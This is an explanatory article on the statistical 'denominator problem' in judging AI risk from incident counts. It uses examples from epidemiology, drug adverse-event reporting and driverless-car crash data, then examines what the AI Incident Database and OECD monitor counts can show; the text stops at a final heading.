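# The denominator problem: why AI incident counts need exposure data

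## Why can a count of incidents not say how risky a system is?

The denominator problem is the difficulty of judging how risky something is from a count of harmful events when nobody knows how many opportunities for harm there were. Epidemiologists and transport safety researchers have long dealt with it. It now arises in artificial intelligence because several organisations keep public lists of AI incidents. One is the AI Incident Database (AIID), an edited collection of alleged harms and near harms, most of them from news reports. When such a list doubles in length, AI systems may have become more dangerous, people may be using them twice as much, or journalists may be paying more attention. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that nobody can distinguish between these explanations using the list alone.

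A few terms make the difficulty exact. The numerator is the number of harmful events that somebody counted, such as crashes or database entries. Exposure, the denominator, is the amount of opportunity for harm, in whatever unit suits the activity: miles for a car, conversations for a chatbot, patients for a diagnostic tool. Harmful events divided by exposure give the incident rate, for example injury crashes per million miles. Total harm is the number of harmful events that actually happened, whether or not anyone wrote them down. The reporting probability is the chance that an event that happened appears in the source one is counting from. These quantities fit together in one identity:

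$$\text{expected recorded count} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per unit of exposure} \times \text{reporting probability}$$

The first two factors on the right multiply to give total harm, and the third is the share of that harm that gets recorded. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that raw incident counts from any source mix the tendency to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per unit of use. The count alone gives one equation with three unknowns, so it can't determine how often use leads to harm.

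### An invented example

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million uses in its first year and 300 million in its second. All the numbers here are made up.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses) | 100 million | 300 million | × 3 |
| Harms per million uses | 1 | 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| Total harm | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

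The recorded count triples from 10 to 30, while each use becomes half as dangerous and total harm rises by half. Many other changes could have produced the same counts. The system could have become three times as dangerous while use and reporting stayed flat, or the share of incidents reported could have tripled with nothing else changing.

Finding the denominator does not fully solve this problem. Dividing the chatbot's incident records by its uses gives 0.1 per million in both years, which hides the improvement in safety because the probability that an incident was reported doubled over the same period. If the reporting probability is unknown but steady, it cancels out when one year's rate is divided by another's, so the trend is correct even though the level is not. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute values partly for this reason. Steady reporting is a risky assumption,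 though, for a technology that has become front-page news.

The most useful figure depends on the decision. A person deciding whether to use the chatbot in year 2 needs the rate, which gives the risk of one more use. A clinic that treats the people harmed needs the total harm, because it has to find beds for 150 patients even though the rate is falling. The 30 records only provide cases to investigate and, if they are genuine, a minimum for total harm.

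Total harm also matters more than the rate when deciding whether a growing activity is acceptable at all. The answer depends largely on what the new uses replaced. Suppose the extra 200 million uses in year 2 replaced an older service that caused 2 harms per million uses. The older service would have harmed 400 people and the chatbot harmed 100, so the growth reduced total harm. If the extra uses replaced nothing, those 100 harms are additional. The older service's rate is a benchmark, a rate to compare the system's own rate against. Without a benchmark, even a perfectly measured incident rate does not settle whether a system is safe enough.

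### How epidemiologists build a denominator

A count alone can show that something is wrong when the normal number of cases is known and close to zero, but it cannot show which of two populations is at greater risk. *Measures of Disease Frequency*, an open textbook chapter from Oregon State University, gives an example of each. In 2017/2018, six students fell ill in an outbreak of meningococcal meningitis on the university's campus. The expected number in a normal year is zero, so officials could tell something was wrong without calculating a rate, and the response included compulsory vaccination for students aged 25 and under. The chapter also compares 1,000 cases of flu in the town of Ashland, New Hampshire, with 100,000 in New York City. The larger number does not mean that a New Yorker was more likely to catch flu, because New York City has far more people.

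The standard remedy is the incidence rate, which is the number of new cases divided by the total time that people spent at risk and under observation. This time is measured in person-years, so one person followed for five years without falling ill contributes five person-years. *Measures of Risk*, a lesson from the epidemiology textbook of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes a study that enrolled 2,100 women and checked them yearly for heart disease over four years. Of these women, 700 completed the study without developing heart disease, contributing 2,800 person-years. Another 1,384 dropped out and 16 developed heart disease. The exact date when a woman left or fell ill is unknown, so the convention is to credit her with half of that year. The total for all the women is 6,400 person-years, and dividing 16 cases by 6,400 gives a rate of 2.5 cases per 1,000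 person-years.

Simply dividing 16 cases by 2,100 women and by four years would give 1.9 cases per 1,000 women per year. That is too low, because it treats all the women who disappeared from the study as if they had stayed healthy throughout.

The lesson adds two cautions about denominators that also apply in other fields. First, a denominator should include only people who could suffer the harm. A rate of ovarian cancer should leave out men, and ideally women without ovaries, though researchers rarely have the data for that. Including people who were never at risk makes any hazard look smaller. Second, person-time treats ten people followed for one year as equal to one person followed for ten, which is right only if the risk stays constant. Miles have the same weakness as an exposure unit for driverless cars, since the risk per mile differs between an empty road and city traffic.

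Shares can also mislead about risk. Proportionate mortality is the percentage of all deaths that are due to a given cause. According to the CDC lesson, it is not a rate, because its denominator is deaths and not people. In the lesson's figures for the United States in 2003, accidents caused 21.6% of deaths among people aged 25 to 44, five times their 4.3% share at all ages, yet the younger group's death rate from accidents was slightly lower. Dividing the accident deaths by the populations that the lesson gives or implies yields about 33 per 100,000 people aged 25 to 44 and about 36 per 100,000 at all ages. Accidents make up a larger share of deaths in the younger group because young adults seldom die of anything else.

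### The unit of exposure changes the answer

More than one denominator can be correct, and the choice can change which system looks safer. Flying accidents cluster around take-off and landing, so making a flight at all adds more risk than flying farther. In an invented example, aircraft have one fatal accident per million departures and fly 1,000 miles each time, while buses have one per ten million departures and drive 10 miles each time. The bus is ten times safer per departure, but the aircraft is ten times safer per mile, with one fatal accident in a billion miles compared with one in a hundred million for the bus.

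The right unit depends on the decision. A traveller who has to cover a fixed distance should use the risk per mile. An airline considering whether to replace a direct flight with two shorter ones should use the risk per departure, because the two flights cover about the same distance with twice as many take-offs and landings. Units that sound equally reasonable can therefore rank the same systems in opposite orders. In medical AI, as Santoro notes, the possible units range from single model outputs to whole patient visits.

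### What drug safety does without a denominator

Drug regulators face much the same problem as the people who keep AI incident lists, but with a longer history and far more reports. On March 11, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched its Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which merges older databases of suspected side effects. The FDA says those databases together had received about 6 million reports a year. Reporting is mandatory for drug manufacturers and voluntary for doctors and patients. On the system's public page, the FDA warns that the reports "cannot be used to estimate the incidence (occurrence rates)" of the events in them. It adds that some reports are duplicates and that a report does not prove the drug caused the event.

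Users must accept a longer disclaimer, reproduced by the law firm Reed Smith, before they can search the data. It says that the true incidence can't be determined because events may be under-reported and information is lacking about how often people use the products. In the terms of the identity above, the reporting probability and the exposure are both missing. The disclaimer therefore also rules out using the data alone to track event rates over time or to compare products. Even millions of reports don't supply the missing quantities. The reporting probability also varies. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* says that the time a product has been on the market and publicity about an event can both influence whether anyone submits a report.

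Regulators still have to find dangerous drugs, so they compare reports with other reports. The best-known tool is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed on the UK's Yellow Card database of suspected drug reactions. It starts from a table of four counts. In this invented case the worry is that drug X damages the liver:

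| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of any other reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 20 | b = 180 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 |

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{20/200}{1{,}000/100{,}000} = \frac{10\%}{1\%} = 10$$

Liver injury makes up ten times as large a share of the reports on drug X as of the reports on everything else, which gives a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 10. Drug X easily meets the minimum Evans and colleagues set for calling such a result a signal: at least 3 cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what one would expect if drug and reaction were unrelated.

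The PRR can be calculated without exposure data because exposure cancels out. If ten times as many people took drug X, a and b would both grow about tenfold and the share would stay at 10%. This also makes the PRR useless as a measure of risk, since it is 10 whether those 20 injuries happened among two thousand patients or twenty million. The PRR can also change when the number of liver injuries does not. If a newspaper story about drug X doubles the liver reports to 40, the PRR rises to 18 with no extra injuries. If the drug turns out to cause headaches as well and b rises to 380, the PRR falls to 5 with no fewer liver injuries. A share of reports can therefore mislead in the same way as the share of deaths in the accident-share trap.

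The method can sort reports for further review. Evans and colleagues applied it to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the highest levels of reporting and got 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Doctors already knew about 70% of these reactions, 13% probably came from the disease under treatment, and 17%, or roughly 80 signals, needed a closer look. The large share of known reactions is mildly reassuring because it means the ratio picks up real effects, but we can't tell from the signals how many real reactions stayed below the threshold.

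Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) state in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* that disproportionality measures "cannot estimate risks". A high ratio concerns how likely people are to report a reaction, whereas risk is how likely patients are to suffer it. They criticize a growing number of papers for treating the first as evidence of the second. The FDA makes the same distinction. When it lists a drug in its quarterly report, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, it has begun to evaluate a signal but has not concluded that the drug carries the risk.

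### Small counts and confidence intervals

Chance adds one more difficulty. Go back to the invented chatbot and suppose that year 1 repeats itself forever, with the same use, the same danger and the same reporting. The database would not gain exactly 10 records each time. If the incidents are independent of each other, it would gain between 5 and 16 in about 94 years out of 100, and something outside that range in the rest. A jump from 7 to 14 could easily be luck. As a rule of thumb, a count wobbles by about its own square root, so an expected 10 varies by about 3, or a third, and an expected 1,000 by about 32, or 3%. Big counts are steadier in proportion. (Incidents that come in clusters, say because one faulty update harms many users at once, scatter more widely than this.)

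A confidence interval expresses that chance variation as a range of true rates compatible with the observed count. At the usual 95% level, about 95 in 100 repeated studies would produce a range that contains the true rate. For the 16 cases of heart disease in 6,400 person-years, the standard calculation for independent events gives a range of roughly 1.4 to 4.1 per 1,000 person-years around the estimate of 2.5, so a second study that found 3.5 would not contradict the first.

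The interval accounts only for chance. It runs from about 5 to 18 for the chatbot's 10 records in year 1, and from about 20 to 43 for the 30 records. These ranges do not overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the tripling, even though the system became safer. Dividing the year 1 range by 100 million uses gives 0.05 to 0.18 harms per million, but the true rate was 1 per million. More data of the same kind would only narrow the range around the wrong number, because the database missed nine out of ten harms.

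## How many miles show that a driverless car is safer than a person?

Miles are a natural unit of exposure for driverless cars, and operators can log every one. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles are needed to draw statistical conclusions about deaths, injuries and crashes. Google's self-driving fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes and no deaths. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet ten times as deadly as that would still have had an 87% chance of driving 1.3 million miles without killing anyone.

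### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If F is its death rate per mile, the chance of getting through one mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and the chance of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. A clean record is good evidence when a fleet as deadly as human drivers would be unlikely to achieve it. For a confidence level C, that chance should be no more than 1 − C, which gives the miles needed:

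$$R^n = 1 - C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

With C at 95% and F at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. For rare events, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so n can be estimated as 3 divided by F.

Once deaths occur, showing that a fleet is safer takes more miles. Estimating its death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because the margin of error relative to the rate is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% less deadly than human drivers takes about 11 billion miles at 95% confidence and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. With 5 billion miles, that chance would be 50%.

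| Miles needed | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record, 95% confidence | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% improvement shown, 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The miles fall so steeply from left to right because the evidence lies in the events, and injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. The size of the improvement matters even more. If H is the human rate and A is the improvement as a fraction, Kalra and Paddock's formula for the bottom row can be rearranged as:

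$$n \approx \frac{6.2}{H} \times \frac{1-A}{A^2}$$

An 80% improvement over human drivers takes 1/64 as many miles to show as a 20% improvement. A 5% improvement takes 19 times as many miles as a 20% improvement, or 215 billion miles if the measure is deaths.

That formula is unreliable for large safety improvements, where it gives the lowest mileages. For an 80% reduction in deaths, it gives about 177 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would average only 1.9 deaths over that distance and would have none about one time in seven, so even a record of no deaths would not reach 95% confidence. The error comes from the normal approximation, which treats counts as if they followed a bell curve. Kalra and Paddock restrict it to cases with more than 30 expected events. An exact calculation for the same 80% reduction gives about 580 million miles.

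### Do the miles have to stand alone?

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called that figure silly, since 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would need only 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but a company with 100,000 cars on the road has already released them. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that RAND had asked whether test-driving could justify mass use before it began, which is a harder question than whether a fleet already in mass use has proved safe.

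Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, has a different complaint about the RAND report. Its calculation leaves out everything about a car except its miles, although nobody would build one without many precautions that give some confidence in its safety before it reaches the road. He would ask how much the miles add to that confidence. In an invented example, a car is either a fifth as deadly as human drivers or twice as deadly, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. Someone who gave the safer possibility a 50% chance beforehand should now give it 88%, and someone who gave it 90% should now give it 98%.

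This makes the mileage requirement easier to meet for a developer with good prior evidence, but much of the argument then depends on how good that evidence is. Strigini himself says that strong claims remain hard to prove. In their simple form, both approaches also assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, while real fleets change their software and move into new cities.

### What the injury record shows

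Ten years after the RAND report, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. Over that distance, this amounts to roughly 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the benchmark rate. Chance cannot explain a gap that size, so the result depends on whether the benchmark is fair and whether both rates cover the same kind of crash.

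The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under its 2021 Standing General Order (SGO), which covers vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Removing duplicates reduced the 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024 to 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded incidents off public roads, those with a human driving, and non-crashes such as a parking gate's arm hitting the car, which left 736.

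Most of the 736 crashes were trivial, and people do not call the police about a scratched bumper. The three researchers therefore judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name on it, and at least two of them had to agree. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

The result depends on which crashes are counted. Of the 736 crashes, 372 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel, which drove about 50 million miles in the period. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. Teoh and colleagues counted only the 64 that were possibly police-reportable, which gives 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate (rate ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). Counting only the 25 they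 considered clearly reportable would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate.

The researchers checked their coding by looking for signs of police involvement in the SGO reports. They found them in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of those they were unsure about and 16% of the rest, and concluded that their method was conservative. This is open to doubt because the last group is so large that the percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 that the researchers kept. If the count of 64 Waymo crashes is too low by the same proportion, the error would matter little, since the reduction would be 64% instead of 68%.

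Waymo's mileage in a single city can be too low to show whether it is safer than human drivers. In Austin, its crash rate was slightly higher than theirs, at 3.60 per million miles against 3.48, but that rate is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so Waymo could be several times safer than human drivers there or several times more dangerous.

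### How the human benchmark is built

For injury crashes, IIHS and Waymo report nearly the same overall reduction from very different rates:

| Injury crashes per million miles | IIHS: Waymo | IIHS: human | Fewer | Waymo's page: Waymo | Waymo's page: human | Fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.33 | 81% | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
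| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.73 | 77% | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| All locations | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The human rate in San Francisco is more than five times as high on Waymo's page as in the IIHS study. Part of the gap exists because Waymo raises the human rate to account for injury crashes that are never reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of the total. The correction divides the rate by 0.68, so without it Waymo's human rate of 6.71 would be about 4.6.

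Geography probably explains most of the remaining difference. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urbanized area, including Oakland and other surrounding areas, although Waymo's driverless cars then stayed roughly within San Francisco County. Waymo starts from county data and gives more weight to the small areas where its cars drive most. This raises the benchmark because dense districts have more crashes per mile. The IIHS figures for San Francisco also cover a different period, with 16 million Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's figures cover 82 million miles in the Bay Area up to June 2026, with weights based on where the larger service drives.

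Weighting by location seems right in principle, because a car that works downtown should be compared with people driving downtown. But it leaves other differences uncorrected, such as time of day, which Waymo cannot adjust for because the human mileage data are annual averages. The police data also have weaknesses. In release notes for its data, Waymo (2025) said it had stopped showing police-reported crashes on its page because of systematic problems with California's police reports. The 35% reduction that IIHS found for police-reported crashes of all kinds in San Francisco relies on those reports.

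The two overall reductions are similar because each source treats Waymo and human crashes alike. Teoh and colleagues left out Waymo crashes too minor to report, such as one where a person complained of pain but left the scene, and did not correct for crashes that human drivers failed to report. Waymo counts every alleged injury in its own crashes and corrects the human rate for unreported crashes. Switching from the IIHS method to Waymo's multiplies Waymo's overall rate by 2.4 and the human rate by 2.5, so the ratio is almost unchanged.

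The two sources agree to within one percentage point partly by luck. Their figures for individual cities differ, with neither source consistently higher, and the IIHS figures rest on seven injury crashes in Phoenix, five in San Francisco and two in Los Angeles. There is good evidence for a large reduction, but not for the exact percentage. Both sources also take the denominator from Waymo, since nobody else counts its miles.

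Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, which have no occupants to injure, rather than from driving skill. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down by 82%. Teoh and colleagues point out that empty trips also add traffic. At Waymo's own rates, though, injury crashes would rise overall only if its cars drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

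### Crashes and crashed vehicles

A subtler mistake can make a driverless fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is. In Waymo's example, two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, although each driver had one crash in 100 miles. If a driverless car travels 100 miles and hits a car from outside its fleet, the company records one crash in 100 miles. That rate is twice the human rate of 0.5, even though the driverless car crashed as often as each human driver did.

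A fair comparison between driverless cars and human drivers counts crashed vehicles for both. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Official summaries usually list crashes, so it is easy to compare a fleet's crashed vehicles with the lower rate by mistake. The RAND report's benchmark of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles also counts crashes, so it is too strict a standard for a single fleet.

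### What the record supports about deaths

The SGO data contain no fatal crash of an automated vehicle between July 2021 and the end of 2024. This is very weak evidence that Waymo's driverless cars are safer than human drivers. The human drivers studied by Teoh and colleagues were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would average 1.1 fatal crashes over their 50 million miles, and would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

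The longer record is more informative but harder to interpret, because Waymo combines fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes. Its rates imply about three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, compared with about 58 at the benchmark rate. So between zero and about three of these were fatal, leaving aside crashes for which Waymo could not obtain a police report. The number may not be zero, since Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker* dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025, though it is an anonymous website and so a weak source.

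Waymo's 271.3 million miles are too few by RAND's measure, which requires 275 million with no deaths and about 435 million with one. But RAND's benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles counts people killed and covers every vehicle on every kind of road. The IIHS rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles fits Waymo's cars better, because it counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes on city streets. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. They would have one or none only about 2% of the time, so one fatal crash would be fair evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. Three would not be, because human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

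Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. The steep fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths likely if Waymo's serious crashes are no more likely to be fatal than those of human drivers, but three crashes are too few to check that.

### Who has to report miles

The SGO requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo chooses to provide its driverless mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies do not, so nobody can tell how common crashes are for their vehicles. Teoh and colleagues found 38 possibly police-reportable crashes in 2023 involving driverless cars from Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operations that October, against 16 for Waymo. Waymo drove 9.1 million miles that year. Cruise had a higher rate of these crashes if it drove fewer than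 about 22 million miles, but IIHS had no mileage figure for Cruise.

The rules for which crashes count toward the numerator have also changed. Since June 2025, the SGO has excluded many minor crashes, including most of those in which another vehicle bumps a stationary driverless car and causes little damage. The automated vehicle was stationary in 58% of the 736 crashes that IIHS studied, so a drop in reported crashes after June 2025 may reflect only the new rules.

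California has gone further than the federal government in its reporting requirements. *Nhtsa autonomous vehicle crash report data*, a 2021 article reposted by techyes, describes state rules that required companies testing automated cars to report their miles and how often a safety driver took over. Test miles with a safety driver are a poor denominator for a commercial service without one, and California's rules do not apply in Phoenix or Austin.

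Before NHTSA amended the SGO in April 2025, the law firm Honigman reported that the agency planned to propose a permanent version of the order and would consider requiring companies to report fleet sizes and miles. The proposal had not appeared by late May 2026, when NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) described the rule as still in planning. In the same notice, the agency declined to add mileage to the existing order because it uses the order to detect defects early, not to compare companies, and can ask a company for its miles during an investigation. It also expects about 5,400 crash reports a year from automated vehicles.

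## What do the counts in AI incident databases show?

The public AI incident databases have no measure of exposure like Waymo's miles. Anyone can submit a news story to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and an editor then checks whether the event meets the definition of an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives that definition as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. If the event qualifies, it gets a numbered entry, and later stories about it are added to that entry. The definition covers allegations and near misses, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. It also leaves room for judgement. The AIID's *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains that editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules.

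Each entry adds one to the count, whether it covers one victim or thousands. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a February post on the database's blog, listed 108 new entries. One concerns a Florida couple who reportedly lost $45,000 to a fake Elon Musk, and another concerns 5,000 Swedish investors who lost 500 million kronor to deepfake advertisements. A third covers the sexualized images that the chatbot Grok made of real people. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, reported an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 such images an hour.

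The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses software instead of editors to track AI incidents. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) collects news in many languages, groups articles that seem to cover the same event, and labels the event an incident if harm occurred or a hazard if it plausibly could. In mid-September 2026, AIM's front page listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards. Some hazards are only warnings, such as an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive said AI might soon be able to take over the internet. Two entries dated September 12 both cover AI executives' call for slower development and look like duplicates. AIM can also undercount, since a single entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), covers a year of scams worldwide and $14 billion in losses.

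Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues tried to clean up this list in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). They removed records in which AI caused no actual harm, merged duplicates, and moved events already covered by other databases into those databases' entries. That left 6,129 incidents found only in the OECD monitor, about a third of the number on its front page.

### How effort and attention drive the count

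*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that seven submitters accounted for more than 70% of the 657 incidents in the AIID in May 2024. Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, had submitted 149 of them. The seven include a rival database and "Anonymous", which may cover many people, so the pool of contributors is somewhat broader than seven people. Still, the count's growth depends partly on how much time Atherton spends submitting incidents.

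Editors also spend time on old events. Atherton (2025) wrote in an earlier *AI Incident Roundup* that the editors had worked through much of their initial backlog by about November 2024. They still add older events. The database gained 148 entries from May to July 2026, but only about a third of the first 122 have an incident date in those three months.

Fifteen of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed AI-generated election videos there and then searched earlier local press coverage. In the *AI Incident Roundup* for those months (Atherton, 2026), he warned that such clusters "should not be interpreted as measures of how frequently harms occurred".

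Judging by its entry numbers, the AI Incident Database added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 in the next three months and then 148. Its home page had reached incident 1781 by late October, an increase of another 163. These figures measure the editors' output, so they would rise if the project hired more editors.

### How people read the yearly totals

The yearly totals have risen steeply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026. The AIID's yearly totals remain provisional even after the year ends. TechRound (2026) reported 346 incidents for 2025, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that figures for past years keep changing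 as the database adds incidents.

If AI use grew by more than 55% from 2024 to 2025, recorded incidents per use fell. Readers seldom see the number presented relative to use. Booth's article begins with the statement that AI's potential to cause harm has become clearer, and cites a 50% annual rise in AIID reports from 2022 to 2024. A paragraph later, Atherton says that part of the rise reflects more media scrutiny.

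In another case, the press coverage dropped all the caveats. Atherton's February roundup had a section headed "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model", which cited 19 of the 108 new entries. Four days later The Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite this as a warning in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, because the "study" was an informal blog post. The entries show swindlers using the same trick from Thailand to Malta, but they can't show how much fraud involves deepfakes, so they don't support terms like "default" or "industrial scale".

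AIID founder Sean McGregor co-wrote that paper, which also warns against treating incident counts as a measure of risk. Two months later, in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) listed the Guardian story among the database's achievements and called the AIID "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world".

Other publishers are more cautious. Our World in Data says the true number of incidents is "likely underreported". Stanford HAI describes the AIID's coverage as "skewed toward English-language media and high-visibility incidents". The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the share would also fall if newspapers published more AI stories on other subjects, such as companies' stock prices.

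### A test against mandatory crash reports

Driverless cars are one of the few areas where the AIID can be checked against an official record. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report every collision within ten days, whether or not the press covers it. Abraham and colleagues compared the two monthly series from 2019 to early 2025. The AIID never had more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

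The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. News can lag behind events, so the researchers also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The highest correlation, 0.199 at a two-month shift, was not statistically significant.

They then sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion", first from the AIID data and then from the collision reports. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement on chance:

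$$\kappa = \frac{15.3\% - 9.7\%}{100\% - 9.7\%} = 0.062$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Part of the mismatch was unavoidable, because the AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months and the state's series never had a month without any. Agreement is still poor when those months are excluded, with the phases matching about a third of the time, compared with roughly a fifth by chance.

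The state and AIID series can diverge, as they did after Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023, which came after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The company's collisions in the state record fell to nearly zero. The AIID series rose over the next six months, though not significantly, and Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a burst of coverage.

The test is unfair to the AIID in one respect, because with so few incidents a month, chance would weaken the correlation even if journalists picked collisions at random. In practice, most collisions are too minor to make the news. The AIID might track serious crashes better than minor ones, but nobody could use it to tell how often driverless cars crash.

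Abraham and colleagues divided the incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) by the miles that companies reported in California. From December 2020 to November 2024, there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was flat, but the rate fell by an average of 0.023 per million miles each month, enough to roughly halve it in four years. The researchers take this to suggest that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the incidents.

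That is plausible, but they haven't shown it. The slope was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, chance would produce a slope at least this steep more than a quarter of the time. The numerator also includes incidents from outside California, while the denominator includes only miles driven in the state. Even a significant decline might only mean that reporters had lost interest in robotaxi mishaps, since the probability that an incident is reported is still unknown.

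### Can experts do better with the same records?

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know an industry can draw conclusions from AIID entries even where a statistical model fails. They demonstrate this on driverless cars, without using the state's figures. They leave out Tesla's incidents, because a human was supervising, and a few from small trials outside California. They assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous while the service stays the same, because that would hurt profits. If so, incidents rise and fall with miles driven, and entries marking a company's arrival or departure show when the miles changed. They pick out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, and Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and exit in October 2023.

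Expert reading of the entries can detect real changes. A search for sudden changes in the official collision series found one in December 2021, six months before Cruise's arrival, and another in August 2023, two months before its exit. But the same search found three other changes that the expert reading missed. The test also wasn't blind, because the experts were the researchers themselves, who had analysed the collision data. A fairer test would give the entries to outside specialists who had never seen the state's figures.

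The bigger weakness is the assumption that the danger per mile does not rise, because anyone who makes it cannot discover a rise. A software update can accidentally make a car less safe, and a new company's cars may be less safe than those already on the road. Abraham and colleagues concede that their reasoning finds changes in deployment and not in underlying risk. Experts may therefore be able to tell from the entries roughly when exposure jumped, at least in an industry with a handful of known companies, but they would need other evidence to say whether the cars became safer.

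### What the entries are good for

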